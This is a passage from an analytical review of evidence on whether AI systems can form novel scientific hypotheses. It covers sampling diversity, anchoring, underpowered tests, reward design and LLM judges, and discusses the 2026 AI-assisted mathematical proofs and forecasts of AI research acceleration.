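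In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. With Tulu 3, diversity stayed at around 30% after preference tuning, compared with 10.8% for direct requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Small models trained on 1,000 AI-written maths questions averaged 37.5% accuracy on three maths tests when the questions came from the best version of Verbalized Sampling, compared with 30.6% when they came from direct requests.

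Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. On a four-point scale of variety, people rated jokes 1.83 when the model was asked directly, 2.93 when it was asked for a plain list of five, and 3.01 when it was asked for a list with probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 92.8% of the valid ones with the plain request and 77.6% with Verbalized Sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

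Increasing variety can also lower quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested newer models and found that Verbalized Sampling increased diversity, but an automated judge gave GPT-5.4's answers 85.2, down from 89.7 for direct requests. If the judge also favours typical text, it would mark down unusual answers even when they were good, so part of this drop may not be real. Combining Verbalized Sampling with a second model that supplied creative prompts gave the best results.

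Zhang and colleagues tested stories, jokes, dialogue, factual lists and maths questions, and mentioned hypothesis generation only as a possible use. Their results are good evidence that tuned models can produce rarer answers than they normally give, which counts against the claim that models cannot produce anything unusual. The results don't show that the rarer answers would include good hypotheses.

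### What papers leave out

Models rarely predict that an effect is absent, and the cause appears to be their training text, in which null results are scarce because they are hard to publish. Preference tuning does not seem to explain the pattern, since Bao and colleagues found that base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than tuned ones.

Bisht and colleagues argue more broadly that papers report the experiments that worked and omit most of those that failed. Papers also omit tacit skill, such as knowing which published recipe needs an undocumented adjustment or which measurement looks too clean to be true. In research on solid battery electrolytes, for example, several laboratories may have tried a family of materials and given up without publishing, leaving no record for a model to learn from. A literature search cannot fill this gap, because it finds only what somebody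 wrote down.

The best evidence that failures contain useful information is a 2016 chemistry study by Raccuglia and colleagues, which Bisht and colleagues cite. A machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed reactions chose conditions for making new compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. But that model was a specialised prediction program, and nobody has shown that a language model trained on laboratory failures would propose bolder hypotheses.

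A model that also learned from failed projects might propose more cautious hypotheses. The published record makes ambitious projects look safer than they are because the failed ones are missing from it, so a model that learned only from papers should, if anything, be overconfident about bold ideas. The missing failures better explain what agents do after a setback than why they prefer safe hypotheses. Papers rarely describe the months between a first attempt that failed and a later one that worked, so a model has few examples of how a researcher decides whether to repair an idea or drop it.

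Safe topics could also be easier for AI systems because more has been written about them. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, studied a tournament between 981 economics papers written by AI agents and 41 written by people. For each paper, Zampa measured how similar it was to its 100 closest matches among about 1.7 million abstracts. AI papers from crowded areas of economics ranked higher than those from sparse areas, while the human papers showed no such pattern.

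This fits the idea that agents do better work where there is more to imitate. However, a language model judged the tournament and may have favoured familiar topics. The sample of 41 human papers is also too small to rule out a similar pattern in human work. If the effect is real, any process that keeps an agent's most successful work will also move its research towards crowded areas, even if nobody intends it.

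### Anchoring to the starting material

Asking a model for an idea grounded in five seed papers encourages it to stay close to them. The simplest test of this anchoring is to let the model search for more papers. Four of the five frameworks that Tang and Yang compared could do this, and the ideas those four generated did move away from the seed papers.

| Framework | Exploration distance | Exploration breadth |
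|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no search | 0.265 | 0.546 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.313 | 0.570 |
| AI Scientist | 0.320 | 0.548 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.328 | 0.563 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.382 | 0.541 |
| Human papers | 0.410 | 0.599 |

The frameworks with search closed between a third and four-fifths of the gap in distance, but improved breadth much less. Searching also didn't generally improve how well they anticipated the next year's topics, and three of the four frameworks trailed the human papers by more than the single prompt did. Tang and Yang found that ideas from different frameworks or different models were still only about 0.57 apart on average.

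The frameworks also differ in how they criticise and select ideas, so search may not account for all of the extra distance. The comparison also doesn't show what effect instructions to be novel had, because every framework included them.

How a system searches the literature may matter more than whether it can search at all. *FlowPIE* (2026) describes a system that looks for new papers repeatedly while it develops an idea, whereas most systems fetch a fixed set at the start. Its ideas were more diverse than those of two rival systems. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), an agent built a network of concepts from earlier work and edited it over several rounds. Its methods were more novel than those from a single prompt or from The AI Scientist. They were more feasible than those of the Stanford team's ideation agent, but not significantly more novel.

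Changing the roles can also help. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) varied the number of agents in a discussion, the number of rounds and the variety of personas, meaning the agents' characters or specialities. It found that increasing any of these made the research ideas more diverse, and that a more varied group of critics made them more feasible. The finding about diversity is more reliable, because GPT-4 was the only judge of the ideas' quality.

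Asking for bolder ideas can reduce their variety. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), which dealt with product ideas, one agent repeatedly rewrote each of 100 ideas to be bolder, and the ideas became much more alike. Eccentric instructions moved ideas further from human ones but left them in clusters. This may be because a model has its own typical notion of "bold" or "eccentric" and applies it to every idea.

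A more successful agent in the same study proposed different solutions to problems that students had identified. Its ideas were the second most diverse among the strategies that involved AI, although people working alone produced more diverse ideas. The result fits Tang and Yang's finding that AI ideas usually bring new methods to old questions. The model's weakness at posing new questions matters less if a person supplies the question. In Tang and Yang's data, AI ideas posed new questions much more often in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

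Anchoring cannot be the whole explanation, because models also produce familiar ideas when they are given no papers. Sternlicht and colleagues found this when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a research area.

### Tests that are too small for ambitious ideas

An ambitious hypothesis can also disappear after a test that had little chance of confirming it. Suppose ulcers take 30 days to heal on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and a new treatment shortens this by three days, or 0.3 standard deviations. A trial with 20 patients per group will find a statistically significant difference only about 15% of the time. This percentage is the trial's power. The number of patients needed per group for 80% power is roughly

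$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 from the wish for 80% power. For *d* = 0.3, each group needs about 175 patients.

A negative result from the small trial is therefore almost no evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis had a 20% chance of being true beforehand, it still has an 18% chance afterwards. The same result from the large trial would reduce that chance to 5%. An agent that treats the two results alike will reject most of the true hypotheses it tests.

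This is a danger for any hypothesis, but more so for ambitious ones. An incremental hypothesis usually starts from a method that others have already tuned, so even its first test is reasonably fair. The first version of a new method often works badly for reasons unrelated to the idea, and its early effect may be small or negative. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped their most ambitious aims after tests of this kind. The 48-hour minimum for exploration did not prevent this, because it did not require larger tests.

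Small tests are still useful. The 350 patients in one large trial would be enough for eight small ones, so a researcher with many ideas might sensibly test eight and repeat the most promising at a larger scale. It would be a mistake to count the rest as refuted. A scaffold could guard against this by making the agent calculate each test's power in advance, and by recording a negative result as inconclusive if the test could easily have missed the effect. The calculation is easy, so the main obstacle is the cost of the larger test. This proposal follows from the statistics, but its effect on agents' choices still needs to be tested.

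### Rewards for finishing and for measurable gains

Training can create the same preference for whatever works the first time. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a program that turns a model's written ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns a score. They used it on ideas for improving a small model's mathematical reasoning and for training a language model faster.

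They then used the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The model, Qwen3-30B, produced better ideas on average, but its best ideas did not improve. It came to rely on a few ideas that were easy to carry out, and its reasoning became shorter.

The reward design helps explain this. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same training set-up, an idea scored zero if its code failed to run. Suppose a simple idea runs in 90% of attempts and reaches 50% accuracy when it does, while an ambitious one runs in 40% and reaches 70%. Their average rewards are 0.45 and 0.28, so training favours the simple idea even though the ambitious one is the better discovery. The ambitious idea would have to run in about 64% of attempts to earn the same average reward.

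This result may mean that the objective is wrong, since science benefits from the best idea in a batch while the reward follows the average. Or it may be that the objective would be fine if the program could carry out complicated ideas reliably. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) used the experiment to test whether models would choose the same next step as the researchers. It reports that ideas with longer reasoning ran successfully less often. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the objective, whereas the researchers chose to improve the program. Both changes might be necessary, because even with a perfect program, the reward would still be based on averages.

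Si and colleagues had more success with evolutionary search, which leaves the model unchanged and records its best ideas. At first, half of the ideas in each new batch combined earlier successes, and the other half had to be completely different from earlier ideas. The share of combinations grew over time.

| Problem | Starting method | Best AI idea | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
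| Training a language model (time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The search also clearly beat independent sampling with the same number of ideas. But it used Claude and GPT-5 models, which are much stronger than Qwen3-30B, so the study is not a clean comparison between search and reinforcement learning. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. The winning idea for mathematical reasoning was to remove parts of the standard training algorithm and tune the settings, which is useful but hardly a new question.

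A different reward can produce different ideas. He-Yueya and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to predict the main insight of a later paper from two earlier ones, and rewarded it for similarity to what the human authors had written. It scored 34% higher than the much larger Gemini 3 Pro. The training papers were all about natural language processing, yet the improvement carried over to fields such as physics and economics. So training can change how a model develops ideas without making it larger, but this model was still rewarded for matching the next step that people took.

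The problem extends beyond training. Bisht and colleagues argue that AI directs research towards questions with a convenient number to optimise. A system can search for a battery material that conducts well, because a computer can estimate conductivity. It is harder to score whether a factory could make or recycle the material, so those questions are more easily ignored.

### Judges that prefer plausible ideas

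If a system generates fifty ideas and keeps one, the judge that chooses has as much influence as the model that wrote them. The judge can do little to protect an unusual idea if it barely separates weak ideas from strong ones. Bao and colleagues tried to stop LLM judges from giving nearly every idea a fairly high rating by telling them to use the extremes of the nine-point scale, but this increased the spread of the ratings by only 0.33 points.

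Their alternative was the small model that they trained on scientists' preferences, known as a reward model because it predicts people's ratings. It has 14 billion parameters, learned from pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, and gives each hypothesis a score *s*. The probability that the scientist preferred hypothesis *i* to hypothesis *j* is then

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

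Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The training also pushed the scores further apart when the scientist's ratings differed more. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the scientist on new pairs.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
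| Best general-purpose reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The last judge looks worse than it should because it rated hypotheses one at a time and often gave both hypotheses in a pair the same middling score. Language models that compared two hypotheses directly were right 53% to 61% of the time, but rewording the question changed their choices. The trained model's advantage is therefore smaller than it appears in the table, though still worthwhile.

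Scoring novelty and feasibility separately is useful because the two often conflict. A model trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis in 41% to 49% of pairs. A system trained only on scientists' willingness to pursue hypotheses would learn their preference for probable ones. With separate scores, a developer could discard ideas below a minimum feasibility score and rank the rest by novelty.

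Bao and colleagues showed that their model can rank hypotheses, which is weaker evidence than showing that a system guided by it finds better ones. Bisht and colleagues also point out a limit of scaffolds in general: criticism and ranking only reorder the ideas that the underlying model has already produced.

### Does more variety lead to better research?

All these remedies are based on the assumption that a wider range of ideas is worth having. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta, tested this assumption on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions. Agents write programs to make predictions from data, and they earn a medal if they do well enough compared with the original human competitors.

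The researchers began with 11,000 existing runs by agents based on six models. They measured how evenly the agents spread up to five initial ideas in each run across types of machine-learning model, such as decision trees and neural networks. Agents with more varied plans won more medals. Stronger models might both produce more varied plans and win more medals, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

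They used a single model, DeepSeek R1, in two scaffolds on 22 of the competitions, with ten runs of each. The normal agents saw their earlier ideas, were told to try different approaches, and moved from simple to complex solutions. For the restricted agents, the researchers removed the instructions about variety and complexity and asked for ideas similar to the earlier ones. This reduced variety as intended. The restricted agents considered at most two types of model in 70% of competitions, compared with 40% for the normal agents.

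The share of runs that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one scaffold and 8.4 in the other. About half of this drop came from two competitions, both about converting written text into its spoken form. The restricted agents repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try.

So a good part of the benefit was protection against programming failures, which should matter less as agents become better programmers. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to remain useful for exploring possible solutions, but say this is hard to measure while programming failures are common. The change in instructions also removed the advice about complexity, so it may have affected more than variety.

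The experiment shows that reducing variety below its normal level does harm. It is weaker evidence that raising variety above that level would help, and it provides little evidence about novel hypotheses because it measured the choice between known types of model. *FML-bench* (2025) found a similar pattern, with similar limits. Among agents that used the same model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. When the scaffold stayed the same and the model changed, variety was not decisive, because the models also differed in reasoning and programming ability.

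### Which causes would better training or scaffolds weaken?

Bisht and colleagues believe that larger models and better scaffolds will not be enough. They argue that a larger model trained on the same papers and preferences would produce the same familiar ideas more fluently. They cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that the choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

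That finding concerns success at set tasks, but scaffolds seem to matter more for the range of ideas. In Tang and Yang's comparison, scaffolds changed exploration distance considerably, and in the tests by Zhong and colleagues, giving each agent its own topic brought diversity close to the human level. Better scaffolds are therefore more likely to weaken anchoring than the other causes. They could also stop agents from treating small tests as decisive where larger tests are feasible.

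Training should weaken the pull towards typical answers, but only if developers change what they reward, because more ratings of the usual kind would preserve it. The reasoning models in Bao and colleagues' survey already proposed hypotheses as varied as those of the human authors, which suggests that the pull is not fixed. The preference for ideas that run the first time should also weaken as agents get better at carrying out complicated ones, and faster if developers reward the best idea in a batch.

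More published text cannot make up for unreported failures, but new kinds of records could. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI systems would enter every hypothesis before testing it. A program can do this automatically, and the register would collect the failures that journals leave out. Agents that work on computers already log their unsuccessful experiments. Tacit laboratory skill is harder to capture. One suggestion is to film experiments and have experienced researchers annotate them, which would be slow and expensive.

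Even with an unbiased model and an ideal scaffold, testing a bold idea would still take time and resources. A proof checker can return a result within seconds, but making and measuring a new battery material can take months. As long as an agent can run only a few such tests, the safer hypothesis will sometimes be the right choice.

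## Will the limitation last?

AI companies release stronger models every few months, so a test of novelty can be out of date by the time its results appear. The table orders the main studies by the age of the strongest models they tested.

| Study | Finding | Strongest models tested | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Li | The model kept a textbook account that the data contradicted | ChatGPT-4 | 2023 |
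| Si and colleagues | AI ideas lost their lead in novelty once researchers tried them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 |
| Bao and colleagues | Models almost never predicted that an effect was absent | o3, DeepSeek-R1 and others | 2025 or earlier |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Agents left evidence unused in 68% of records | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |
| Tang and Yang | Ideas stayed close to the seed papers | GPT-5.4, in 1% of runs | Early 2026 |
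| Chen and colleagues | Models leaned heavily towards combining existing work | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Early 2026 |
| Rowstron and Chadha | Models found many invented laws, but not all | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash | By June 2026 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Agents dropped their most ambitious aims early | Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 |
| Yang and colleagues | Agents rarely discovered altered laws without a hint | GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 |
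| Zhang and Li | Agents often kept familiar answers after the data changed | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | By November 2026 |
| *Strongest public models, December 2026* | | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | Autumn 2026 |

Newer models have overtaken the systems in every row above the last, though by very different margins. The Stanford experiments and the altered genetics task used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. Most of the evidence that AI ideas lack variety comes from models from early 2026 or earlier, many of them small. The evidence on familiar answers is the most recent.

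Stronger models do not necessarily propose bolder ideas. Scores on hidden-rule worlds rose quickly from one generation of models to the next, both in *DiscoverPhysics* and with Albert, but the range of ideas that models propose has not clearly widened. In one study, GPT-5.4 stayed closer to its seed papers than any of the smaller models tested.

### The mathematical results of 2026

The best evidence that the limitation won't last comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its expected pattern. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates,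 2026) reports that the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed the proof the next day, and that other mathematicians ran it through several different checking programs.

A month earlier, a model from OpenAI had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. The conjecture implies that the most extreme focusing must be brief. The proof also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in every dimension. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, reports that the model produced the proof on 18 October and that the Lean version was complete a day later.

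The same announcement reported that OpenAI's model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis on 16 October. This is the conjecture that, roughly, any algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied has a running time that grows exponentially. Most specialists believed it, and hundreds of papers in fields from graph theory to computational biology derive results from it. The disproof counts against the idea that AI systems always defer to the literature, although a system that tries to prove and disprove the same statement in parallel can refute experts without doubting them first.

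*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found nearly the same share, 78 of 372 (21%), in a separate set of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. These figures are evidence against the sceptical explanation that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A computer may refute a general statement by searching through a huge number of candidates for a single counterexample, without any new concept, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

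### How new were the ideas?

Some old problems can be solved without a new idea, so expert opinion matters when judging whether a solution is novel. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses to the October release. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He found this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called both solutions "deeply creative".

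In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity, since the trick was known and only its use was unexpected. But Sauer describes mathematicians as working in much the same way, applying a few tricks again and again. If we call it original when Sauer moves a technique into a distant field, we should say the same of a model.

According to 张's report, the local smoothing proof is based on something less familiar, a new auxiliary differential equation. Mathematicians introduce such an equation, which is not part of the original problem, because its solutions are easier to control and place limits on the quantity of interest. Finding a suitable one is often the main inventive step in this kind of proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise refers to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers of the October release, but he wrote this within days of the release, too soon for anyone to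 have studied them all.

The Riemann proof shows how hard it can be to divide credit between a person and an AI system. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says that he was steering towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them already new, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's argument uses functions that have the same zero many times over, which have no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers.

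Claude and Alpöge imitated those repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, one for each repetition. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the whole numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He says the model contributed central ideas to an argument that clearly derived from an earlier human one, and that a human collaborator had chosen the direction.

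Yates compares the proof to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional players at first thought the move was a mistake. The comparison is useful because Move 37 was original even though people had fixed the rules of Go and what counted as winning.

A fuller verdict must wait until people understand the proof. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog, points out that a proof can now exist without its author understanding it. The post uses the mathematician Daniel Litt's comparison of AI mathematics to a library that contains every possible book. In this comparison, Alpöge found a book with a proof in it, and others can now start reading it. The blogger later accepted a reader's objection that this makes Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted to not knowing how to judge his achievement.

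### Problems set by people and checked by machine

A sceptic can accept all these results and still object that people posed the problems and a computer checked the answers. AI systems have neither advantage in open-ended research. In the same collection of reactions, Nicholas Williams writes that mathematicians also have to think about "what the good conjectures should be in the first place".

Some of the year's results look more like skilled use of existing methods. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The deeper question of whether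 ranks have an upper limit is still open.

In October OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, withheld the proof from publication while checking it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on. A reader who didn't know that work would overestimate the proof's originality, as the Stanford reviewers did with AI proposals whose sources they failed to recognise. But the earlier researchers had not completed the proof, so OpenAI's version may still add a great deal to their work.

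The committee also found that automatic checking could show whether a formal proof was valid, but not whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. So even a verifiable task can depend on human judgement about what to verify.

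The collection also leaves out failures. Henry Wilton, another contributor, complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected its problems or how often its attempts failed. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems, which would make the 372 results a success rate of 9%. OpenAI considers 63% of those results full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. That is remarkable for problems this difficult, but it is better evidence of a model's capability than of its typical performance.

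Selection is a poor explanation for the Riemann proof, because people singled out the problem in advance rather than picking it afterwards because it happened to suit a machine. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that people had long named it as the sign of a dangerously capable AI.

### Does a new proof idea count as a novel hypothesis?

In one sense, proving a theorem clearly involves forming hypotheses. The prover has to think of a guess such as "this equation will control how the waves focus" before anyone can check it, and the guess may be false, or true but useless. An answer can also be original when someone else chose the question. If a hospital director had asked Warren and Marshall what causes most stomach ulcers, "a bacterium" would have been just as bold an answer.

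The claim that language models cannot produce a novel hypothesis is very hard to maintain after 2026. It would require either that people supplied every new idea in these proofs or that the proofs contained no new ideas. Alpöge's account makes the first unlikely for the Riemann proof, and a standard of novelty strict enough to support the second would also exclude most human mathematics.

The results are much weaker evidence about what models propose when nobody gives them a problem to solve. The AI ideas in Tang and Yang's study usually applied new methods to old questions, and the proofs did the same with far deeper methods. A system could be very good at settling existing conjectures and still be poor at choosing new ones.

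They do show that AI systems can pursue a difficult aim under some conditions. A proof checker can confirm each intermediate result but not whether it will be useful, so a long proof requires persisting with a route that might lead nowhere. In the Riemann case, Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and he chose much of the route himself.

A mathematician also knows that a checked step will stay correct. The agents in the shadow evaluations didn't have that assurance, and they gave up ideas after weak tests. Success in proving theorems doesn't show that agents have stopped doing this.

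### A disputed discovery in molecular biology

Experimental science is a harder test, and the evidence from it is thinner so far. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory earlier in the year and that its AI system had made a first discovery there. The system's agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists then test what the agents report.

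According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours on a library of millions of DNA sequences and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described this particular pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique.

The comparison annoyed some biologists. Critics accused the company of exaggeration and pointed to earlier research. One biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. The history of CRISPR supports the critics. Scientists noticed its strange repeats in 1987 but did not show until 2007 that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses, and gene editing followed in 2012.

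If Anthropic is right about the earlier literature, the agents made a new observation. An ambitious hypothesis would require someone to propose what the pattern does, and the result would be a discovery comparable to CRISPR only if experiments supported a surprising answer. Narrowing millions of sequences to one worth studying is still useful work, as MIT Technology Review acknowledges. The announcement is reasonable evidence that agents can find something people had missed, but not that they choose bold explanations or stick with them.

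### ScientistTwo and the search for improvements

Machine learning experiments run on computers, so agents can do all of the work themselves. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and the University of Waterloo, gave a group of agents 107 problems from papers accepted at leading conferences. The agents improved on the human method in 86 of them (80.4%), by an average of 25.2%. Automated reviewers also scored the agents' papers higher than the average accepted paper.

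ScientistTwo first lists the limitations of the best human method and writes ideas for overcoming them. A program scores the ideas for novelty, and the agents start with the highest-scoring ones. They try each idea on part of the benchmark. They discard an idea that does much worse than the human method and move a clearly better one to the full benchmark. They send anything promising back for more engineering, but drop it if it hasn't succeeded after a fixed number of attempts. In later rounds, the agents combine what they have learned with new ideas from the original list, which keeps them from only refining their early favourites.

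This is good evidence that agents can carry an idea through many failures and revisions. The design also counters two faults of the shadow evaluations by giving an idea several chances and continuing to bring in untested ones. But people had chosen the problem, the benchmark and the method to beat. An idea that began from a different view of the problem, or that needed months of work before it did well, would probably fail the first test. The search also ends once a set number of ideas has beaten the human method, so it favours the improvements that are easiest to reach.

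Beating a published method is also easier than inventing it, because the paper shows what works and often what doesn't. Human researchers regularly beat the previous year's best method too. A fairer comparison would give people the same papers, computing power and time. Scores from automated reviewers add little evidence about novelty, because LLM judges are unreliable at assessing AI-written ideas.

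ScientistTwo's success, like the mathematical results, came in work whose aim was fixed in advance. That success weakens the claim that agents can't pursue a hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether they would choose one that required a new benchmark.

### Reasons to expect the caution to persist

A program can check whether a result is correct or a score has risen, but not whether a question was worth asking. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which calls the company's October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that outside experts must help turn into understanding.

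Output can also grow faster than significance. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that reports of software security flaws increased sharply that year, but that the more severe categories generally increased less. Databases of flaws that attackers had exploited also grew much more slowly than databases of all known flaws. In mathematics, submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, but the study found the value of the extra work hard to measure. The study predates the October results, which included problems of undisputed importance.

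Judging importance may be partly automatable. Leech and colleagues count 90 solutions in the October release to problems that AI systems had ranked among the 500 most important. But mathematicians have written about those problems for years, and a model can learn from that record, which doesn't exist for a new question.

Slow experiments are harder to overcome. The local smoothing proof went from a first version to a complete computer check in a day. Anthropic's biology agents found their pattern in 21 hours, but the experiments that could show what it does require living cells and people to carry them out. Faster reasoning doesn't speed up cell division, so tests in such fields will remain scarce, and that scarcity will continue to favour safe hypotheses.

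The lack of records of failure may become less of a problem, at least for AI companies. If OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved 372, the company has records of more than 3,600 unsuccessful attempts. Outsiders have very little of this material. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the published results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Companies can train on their own failures in mathematics and computing, but most chemistry and biology laboratories still don't publish theirs.

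### Reasons to expect it to end

Scores have risen quickly on tests that cannot be solved by recalling the literature. Confident predictions about what AI will not do soon have also often been wrong. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the proof was announced. Some had probably not updated their forecasts for a while, but few can have expected it in 2026. Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days.

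Longer runs should also help, since an agent with more time can repair an idea after its first failure. But neither Station's agents nor GPT-6 Astra in its simulated room gained much from a higher limit, so time alone is not enough. An agent must also be able to recognise that an idea deserves more work.

Developers could train models to overcome this limitation. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that "you can definitely test", but it is hard to find a test for a good research decision. Rewarding a model for matching the next human paper teaches it to take the steps that people took, and rewarding average gains favours ideas that work the first time. A developer could instead reward decisions that turned out well much later, such as returning to an idea after a failed test. Computing research produces many such cases in a few days,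 so models would probably learn this skill there first. It is uncertain whether the skill would carry over to fields where each case takes years.

### Two views of the next few years

Some forecasters expect AI to overcome these limits very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) present the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

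Their main evidence is an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

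In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the same investigation as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

The forecasts make a strong assumption about open-ended research. One extrapolates "research taste", roughly the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, by assuming that it rises steadily as AI improves, and gives a date of July or September 2027. In a more detailed model, which Lifland and colleagues adjusted to fit METR's estimate, AI typically reaches the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That level is inferred from the speed of progress, but agents' choices were poor when examined directly in the shadow evaluations.

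Those two pieces of evidence don't directly contradict each other. The shadow evaluations were small and used older models. Much of the research at an AI company also has a measurable aim, such as lower training costs. An agent could have good taste in that kind of work but poor taste in open-ended questions where progress is hard to measure.

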